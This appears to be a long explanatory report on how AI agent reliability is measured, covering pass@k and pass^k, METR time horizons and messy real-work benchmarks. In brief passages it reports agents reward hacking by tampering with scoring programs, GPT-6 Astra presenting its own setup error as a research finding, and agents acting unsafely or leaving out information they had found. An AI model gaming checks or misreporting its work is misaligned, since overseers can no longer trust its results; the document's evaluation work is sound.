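The real runs would be necessary because an agent, unlike a marble, can correct itself. At 98% accuracy per step, an agent that never repairs its errors would complete the whole chain 30% of the time, while one that immediately repairs 90% of them would complete it 89% of the time. A guess of 85% would be far too high for the first agent and slightly too low for the second, and an employee who had seen only a few flawless expense claims could not tell which agent they had.

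## Success scores that hide inconsistency: pass@k and pass^k

Instead of relying on a few expense claims, the employee could look up the agent's score on a published test. But most published scores are averages. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks would average 60%, and so would one that solves every task 60% of the time. After one success on a task, the first agent would always solve that task again, while the second would still fail it 40% of the time.

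### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose a tester runs an agent n times on each task, and it succeeds c times on a given task. Its success rate on that task is c/n, and the average of these rates over all tasks is called pass@1.

Two other scores describe several attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimate of pass@k in 2021, for models that write code. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. For each task, the estimates are

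pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. In other words, the tester looks at every possible group of k runs. pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with no failures. The tester then averages each score over the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeded in seven of ten runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Only one of these groups consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Another 35 consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. A developer could truthfully report the agent's pass@3 of 99%, its average success rate of 70%, or its pass^3 of 29%.

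### Two agents that average 60%

| | Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks | Agent B solves every task 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

Agent B's scores are 1 − 0.4^8 and 0.6^8. Agent A's never change, because repeating a task always gives it the same result.

A user who gives either agent 100 different tasks, once each, should expect about 60 successes. The agents differ when tasks repeat. The user can try agent A once on each job, keep it for the ones it gets right and do the rest by hand. If the month-end reconciliation is one of the jobs agent A gets right, it will get all twelve months of the year right. Agent B has a 0.2% chance of getting all twelve right, and no trial run would show which months it will get wrong.

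If an agent succeeds at a task once, the chance that it succeeds on a second run is pass^2 divided by its average success rate. This chance is 100% for agent A and 60% for agent B.

Agent B is the better choice for a user who can easily check its results, such as a programmer with thorough automatic tests, because eight attempts will almost always include a success. Agent A will fail the same 40% of tasks however often it tries, but it is the better choice for an accountant who would have to redo the work to check it.

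It takes two runs of each task to distinguish the two agents. Agent A will get the same outcome both times on every task, while agent B will get different outcomes on 48% of them.

### Repeated runs in 2026

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Programs checked the final state of the company's records, so an agent that reported success but changed the wrong record failed.

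| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Share of successes that came from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column, pass^20 divided by average success, is the chance that a random successful run was on a task the model never failed. The chance was 71% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B, although Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 were 9 points apart on average success but 30 points apart on pass^20.

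If Claude Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, like agent B, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Its actual results were much closer to agent A's. Some of the variation may also have come from the simulated customers, whose replies could differ between runs.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with only three runs per task. It tested coding agents on 284 tasks that involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganizing code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4 averaged 43.5% but solved only 29.2% of tasks in all three runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 31.6% and 14.4%. An AI model graded part of the work, so inconsistent grading may account for some of the gap.

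Newer models are inconsistent too. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks in industrial data analysis. Agents had to stop or change course whenever a check showed that the data could not support the next step. Running a forbidden calculation counted as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. Depending on the model, agents solved 23% to 37% of tasks at least once in three runs and 10% to 29% in all three. Two retries would not have rescued most tasks, because the agents failed them in all three runs.

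### Where the variation comes from

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a test score depends on luck. They tested three models in two harnesses, with two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times on 500 software problems, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between runs. A gain of two or three points measured from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

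Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, was set to zero. At zero the model should always choose the most likely token, but rounding and the way servers group requests can slightly change the calculations. Two runs of a task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the problem. Setting the temperature to zero could also make an agent worse. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

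Unclear instructions are another cause of inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. One strong agent, using GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to state what the automatic checker required. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61% to 67%, and Kimi 2.5's from 36% to 38%. Some of the apparent unreliability had come from agents interpreting vague requests in reasonable ways that didn't always match the checker's requirements.

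Ordinary users can't copy that remedy exactly, because the researchers consulted the checker's code when they wrote the new instructions, but users can answer questions. When a simulated user explained what had gone wrong and let the agent retry up to five times, GPT-5's pass^3 reached 63%. With the same number of retries but no explanation, it reached 56%, slightly less than clear instructions achieved without any retries.

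Cosmetic changes to the screen, unrelated to the task, also affected some agents. They lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

### The Princeton reliability study

pass^k counts only whether runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, split their four questions about reliability into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them | Main result |
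|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; similar actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time | Five runs of each task | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Deliberate faults, altered formats and five paraphrases of each task | Most models coped with faults and new formats; sensitivity to wording varied widely |
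| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines them | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on only one of the two tests |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule; how much harm this does | An AI model examined records of the runs | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

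Calibration means an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination means it is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

The 15 models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested them on GAIA, with 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, and on the airline part of τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models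 have more ways to approach a task.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)^2

Agent A has an outcome consistency of 1 on every task, and agent B has 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its outcome never varies. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though hardly any user would prefer the earlier version. Its pass^3 rises from 0.1% to 12.5%. Agents can therefore become much more dependable in the everyday sense while their accuracy rises and their consistency score stays flat.

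Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. They argue that an agent with a fixed, known set of failures is easier to debug and to deploy safely than an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably. Inconsistency can also be harmful in itself. In their example, an airline's agent approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two, which is unfair to some customers whichever answer is correct.

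The study's first version covered 14 models and found "only modest reliability gains", according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The current paper and its online version, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, both list 15 agents, and the tracker reaches the same conclusion. Princeton has paused adding new models to its broader leaderboard, *HAL*. The repeated runs by Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues are more informative about GPT-6 Astra and other recent models.

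### The case for pass@k

If attempts take little time and money and a program can reliably recognize a correct result, failed attempts hardly matter. Agent B then needs an average of 1.7 attempts per task, and the user never has to see the failures. Programmers often use coding agents this way.

A high pass@k can also be an early sign that developers could make a model reliable on those tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded passing automatic checks on business tasks. Its average success rose from 52% to 61%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 5 or 20 attempts hardly changed. The training had mostly made it more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. But they caution that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model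 can do after training.

pass^k can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^100 of only 37%. A firm that gives an agent a thousand different jobs, once each, should expect the same number of failures from agent A as from agent B, so average success is the number it needs. For brainstorming, a user may want different results every time. But pass^k does not penalize an agent for reaching the right result by different routes. Only metrics that compare the agent's actions do that.

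The case for pass@k is weaker when the check is imperfect. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and also a share w of the wrong ones, and the user retries until a result passes. The accepted result is then correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)w)

With w at 25%, an agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts gives the user a correct result 86% of the time, while one that succeeds on only 10% does so 31% of the time. On a hard task, most retries are extra chances to make a mistake that the check can't detect. An agent that retries the reconciliation until the totals agree may therefore end with a silent failure.

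Some actions also can't be repeated safely. If an agent has sent a refund to the wrong customer, a second attempt may send another.

### What small samples do to the scores

If an agent succeeds in all three of its runs, its estimated pass^3 is 100%, but the results are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. If it fails all three, its estimated pass@3 is 0%, although a fourth attempt might succeed. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero in both cases, so the estimates look most certain when every run has the same result.

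Raising the observed success rate to the power k, instead of using the counting formula, overestimates pass^k on average because lucky samples raise the result by more than unlucky ones lower it. For the agent that succeeded in seven of ten runs, this shortcut gives a pass^3 of 0.7^3, or 34%, instead of 29%. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k is too low on average. Applying either shortcut to an agent's overall average success rate is a bigger mistake. For agent A, it would give a pass^8 of 1.7% when the true figure is 60%.

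More runs also can't make up for too few tasks. If a tester chooses M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the variance of the average score, as an estimate of how the agent would do on all tasks of that kind, is

τ²/M + q/(MN)

Here τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

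With 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, agent B's average has a standard error, or typical error, of 2.4 percentage points. Agent A's is 11 points, because the other 19 runs of each task only repeat the result of the first. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a case in between and found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points and made a tester far too confident about how the agent would do on other tasks.

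## What a 50% time horizon measures

An agent that averages 60% on a test might do so on ten-minute tasks or on week-long ones. METR's 50% time horizon combines success rate and task length in one number. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon should therefore finish about half of the tasks that take a person a day and a half of work, but an employee could easily read the number as a promise that it will finish all of them.

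### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts with a set of tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 set, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with full instructions and automatic pass/fail scoring.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that skilled professionals make about four timed attempts at a typical task. METR calculates the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, ignoring failed attempts. If one person needed one hour and another needed four, the task length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

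Next, the agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. METR compares its success rate with the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match each model's passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others in the set. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P(t) to any success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

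p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### One model at five success rates

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March it lowered the model's 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes, because a term in its fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models. A METR research note from the same month implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Together these horizons give a β of about 0.6, which the formula uses to give the other rows of this table.

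| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

So the same agent has a horizon of 12 hours if failing half the time is acceptable, but just over an hour if it can fail only one time in five. It can also succeed at tasks longer than 12 hours. Its chance of completing a 24-hour task is 40% according to the curve, compared with 25% under the half-life model.

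The 99% figure comes from the formula, and no one has measured it. METR declines to report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be so short that designing and timing them would be hard. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly failed one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%. The figure is very sensitive to β. If β were 1, the 99% horizon would be seven minutes. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

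An agent's 50% horizon can fall when the agent does better on short tasks. When an analyst at METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because a logistic curve allows for hardly any failures on very short tasks. If an agent fails a few, the curve has to be shallower to fit them, which keeps it higher on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

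### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to human time, so it doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours falls somewhere between two extremes: always completing half of all 12-hour tasks and never the other half, or having an even chance on each one. METR found this kind of mix with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed each of the mixed tasks half the time, then after one success on a task near its horizon, it would have a five-in-six chance of succeeding on that task again. Each task had only a handful of runs, however, so GPT-5 might still occasionally fail the tasks it passed every time.

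Other models show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across repeated runs by 26 models, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. This would have happened about 60% of the time if the runs had been independent and the success rate had depended only on the model and the task's length. Zhao cites an analysis of the same kind of data that measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be more than five times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard for the agent. Much of the uncertainty in a horizon is therefore about which tasks an agent can do, and a few trials of the actual job can reduce it. The length of the month-end reconciliation alone can't show whether the agent would nearly always succeed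 at it or nearly always fail.

The third misreading is to measure a task by how long it takes someone who already knows the project. METR times skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without that familiarity, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they are usually slower. Suppose the employee can reconcile the accounts in six hours after years of practice, while an outside accountant would need 15. The employee might look up a six-hour task on Claude Opus 4.6's curve and find a 60% chance of success. But on METR's scale this is a 15-hour task, for which the curve gives 47%.

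Even the 47% figure would apply only if accounting were like the software work in METR's tests. METR has found that time horizons in other fields are growing similarly but differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's test tasks are also less messy than most real jobs, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

### The November 2026 update

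By spring 2026, the tests were no longer hard enough for the best agents. METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

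Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The report also put the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, which is roughly threefold growth a year.

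METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, so a horizon of one week doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra will finish any particular week-long job. If its curve were as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean a horizon of about four hours at 80%. Fast growth shortens the wait for reliability. With the same curve and a doubling every 3.6 months, agents would take about a year to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. Going from 50% to 99% would take more than three years, though that estimate depends on the least certain part of the curve.

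Agents did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. In one, they designed new AI tests for METR's own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few such tasks to support a trend line like the one for software, but they show that an agent's horizon on work with an automatic check is a poor guide to how it will do on work without one.

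Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' records of their own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. According to Faisal, the internal horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from the models' scores on a separate index of AI ability, so the comparison isn't with METR's own measurements of the same models. The comparison is a stronger objection to people who apply METR's trend to all research work than to METR, which warns against doing so.

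### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Horizons are least certain for the strongest agents, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour point estimate literally.

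That interval reflects chance in which tasks METR happened to include and how the runs happened to go. Choices in the analysis matter as well. The March research note tried several for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Adjusting for random error in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
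| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting human times | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Almost the whole drop without public tasks came from a few research engineering tasks, which shows how much a headline horizon can depend on a handful of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of these engineering tasks, and those gains seem to be real. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.

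Human times are noisy because people work at very different speeds. The note estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest recorded times, so an agent that completes a "20-hour" task may have done only 12 hours of work. The adjustment in the table is a rough correction for this, and according to the note, the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

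Another correction, for failed human attempts, has the opposite effect. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, but when someone gives up after five hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters for the newest figures because most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

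METR replies that reasonable changes to the method mostly leave its results inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The growth rate is also much more robust than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version that ErnestScribbler tried, since an error that doubles all horizons doesn't affect how fast they grow. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times would understate the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

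METR's chart is therefore more reliable for planning for next year than for deciding what to delegate today. A forecast depends mainly on the growth rate, but someone delegating work now needs to know whether the agent's horizon is really 5 hours or 12.

### When more time does not mean more difficulty

A horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian used records of which models had solved each of the 228 tasks to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that difficulty with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

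The researchers replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible one and tested both on tasks not used for fitting. The flexible version predicted success better on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the flat stretch makes little difference for recent agents.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

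The same problem could return with longer tasks. All 228 tasks take 30 hours or less, and there is no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If week-long tasks were only slightly harder for AI than two-day ones, a small gain in ability would lengthen horizons a lot. If they were much harder, horizons could stall while agents kept improving.

### Runs that cheat

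Sometimes an agent passes the automatic check without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and its own staff to find suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Such decisions can have a large effect on the horizon when the curve is as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs on 12-hour tasks, but cheats in ten of the passes. If METR accepted every pass, the 50% horizon would be 12 hours. If it counted the ten as failures, the success rate would be 40% and the horizon about six hours, assuming β stayed the same. If it excluded them, there would be 40 successes in 90 runs and a horizon of about eight hours.

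Counting runs in which the agent cheated as failures may understate what it can do, because it might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving those runs out probably overstates its ability, because agents have most reason to cheat on the tasks they find hardest. Counting them as successes partly measures how well the agent can fool the scoring program. An employee who wants correct accounts should prefer the six-hour figure, which counts only honest successes.

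## From clean tests to messy work

Even a horizon that counts only honest successes is limited to tasks like METR's, which have full instructions and a program that can check the result. The month-end accounts have neither. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The same model succeeded in 62.5% of attempts at everyday office jobs, such as reconciling expenses, in folders that included outdated files.

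### What makes a test clean

A clean test has four properties that real work often lacks. Its instructions are complete, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, the agent needs no knowledge from outside the task, and a program can score the result.

An agent that has the necessary skill can still fail because its instructions are incomplete or its environment changes. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, clearer instructions made agents more consistent on desktop tasks, while irrelevant changes to the screen made some agents less consistent. Changes that affect the task are harder to deal with because they can make correct work wrong. If a supplier sends a corrected invoice while the agent is halfway through the accounts, a payment it has already matched may no longer match the invoice.

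Missing context slows people down too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an experiment in which skilled outside contractors who didn't know METR's code took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix the same problems in it. An agent also starts without knowing the project, and unlike a contractor, it often has nobody to ask.

Automatic scoring makes a task easier to train on, and an agent can often run the same kind of check while it works. Automatic scoring also makes success easier, because the agent only has to pass the scoring program's checks.

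To measure messiness, METR listed 16 factors that could make real tasks harder than its test tasks. For example, the agent may have to look for missing information, coordinate with others in real time, work with a limited resource or avoid mistakes it can't undo. A task gets one point for each factor that applies. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The month-end accounts would score at least five because they come from real life, information is missing, the situation can change, some mistakes are permanent and no program can fully score the result.

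On messier tasks, agents did worse than the tasks' length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The figure is a rough guide to newer agents, because the models date from early 2025 or before and METR's staff judged which messiness factors applied. It also doesn't cover tasks with ten or more points, since METR had none.

METR found that agents were improving about as fast on its messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, but more recent progress may be less even. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

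### Scoring the same work twice

A lower score on a messy test could simply mean that its tasks are harder. In August 2025, METR avoided this problem by scoring the same work in two ways. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the code as a whole, which it called holistic scoring, and judged none of it ready to use as it stood. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

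With 18 tasks, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. But the tasks and the agent were the same in both cases, so the difference between 38% and zero came entirely from requirements that the automatic tests didn't cover.

The agent's code still had some value. METR estimated that code which passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while an experienced developer needed about 78 minutes to do a whole task. A developer who tried the agent first, finished the code that passed and started over on the rest would spend about 58 minutes per task on average instead of 78. This estimate leaves out the time spent giving the agent its instructions and finding out what was wrong with its code.

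### Everyday chores among messy files

*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested agents in workspaces with messy files and conflicting sources. Its 100 tasks follow patterns in more than 10 million user requests, which *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes as real and anonymized. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) gives examples such as reconciling expenses, replying to long email threads and booking venues. Agents had to work from emails, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs, some of them out of date, and a few workspaces contained malicious instructions planted to mislead the agents.

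Ewington-Pitsos ran 12 models in five harnesses, for 53,100 runs in all. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 62.5%, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 61.4% at about a sixth of the cost. The harness hardly mattered, since average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. OpenClaw, whose foundation released the test, had the highest average.

*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of the failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. So in about 44% of all failures, the agent had found the right information but left it out of the result. For example, an agent that reconciles the accounts might find last month's refund and never mention it. The employee would have to repeat part of the work to notice the omission.

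Rubio-Licht also reports that GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 75% to 49% when the testers repeated the tasks two more times. This probably means that it solved 75% of tasks at least once in three runs and 49% in all three, because a single round at 75% would be surprising for a model that averaged 62.5%. On this reading, GPT-6 Astra solved about half of the tasks every time, never solved a quarter, and solved the remaining quarter in only one or two runs. After one success, its chance of succeeding at the same task again would be roughly 85%. If it had instead had an independent 62.5% chance of solving each task on each run, it would have solved only 24% of them in all three.

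Correct results sometimes came with unsafe actions. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 otherwise correct runs, or about one in ten. The failures included recommendations to make payments, though these were simulated. About 49% of all runs were correct, but only 44% were both correct and safe. The employee would miss this kind of failure by checking only whether the totals were right.

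ShellBench shows that short tasks, familiar to the person delegating them, can still go wrong four times in ten with one of the strongest models available. It doesn't show how many of those failures the mess itself causes. Measuring that would require a second version of the same 100 tasks, with the outdated files removed and the requests written out in full.

### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, the research organization Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

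Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes, despite a score of 65%, so that score doesn't mean the work is two thirds of the way to automation. Meeting most requirements often isn't enough. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. The requirements it misses may also be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

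In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do, rather than as the result of a mistake in its setup. The experiment had finished and the report had a conclusion, so someone who read only the report would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

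Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, although those two models had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

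Epoch's results may make agents look slightly worse than they are, because the staff removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one attempt and that Epoch now partly automates. Models will always fall short on a test that drops tasks once they can do them, even while they take over more of the job. Epoch's standard is also demanding, since many managers accept a person's first draft even when it needs revision.

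### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and counts a project as automated only if the result is acceptable as paid work. A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues gives the best automation rate as 2.5% and GPT-5's as 1.7%. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or had unusable files. These figures come from the test's first results in late 2025, when agents already did well on many clean tests. They show how badly agents did on whole projects at that time, but they are too old to indicate what a current agent could earn.

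Newer tests give much higher scores. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models tested on simulated nine-hour workdays, in which they had to follow company rules as their responsibilities changed. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 completed fewer than 20%.

Claude Fable 5.2's result is good news for anyone who wants to delegate long, changing work. It is also higher than any model's score on ShellBench's chores, so messy tests don't all give low scores. But the models differed widely, and most couldn't handle a workday, so "agents can handle a workday" would be a poor summary. A simulated company can change its priorities during the day, but all the information an agent needs still has to be somewhere in the simulation. An unwritten agreement, like the one about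 the dinner, would be difficult to include.

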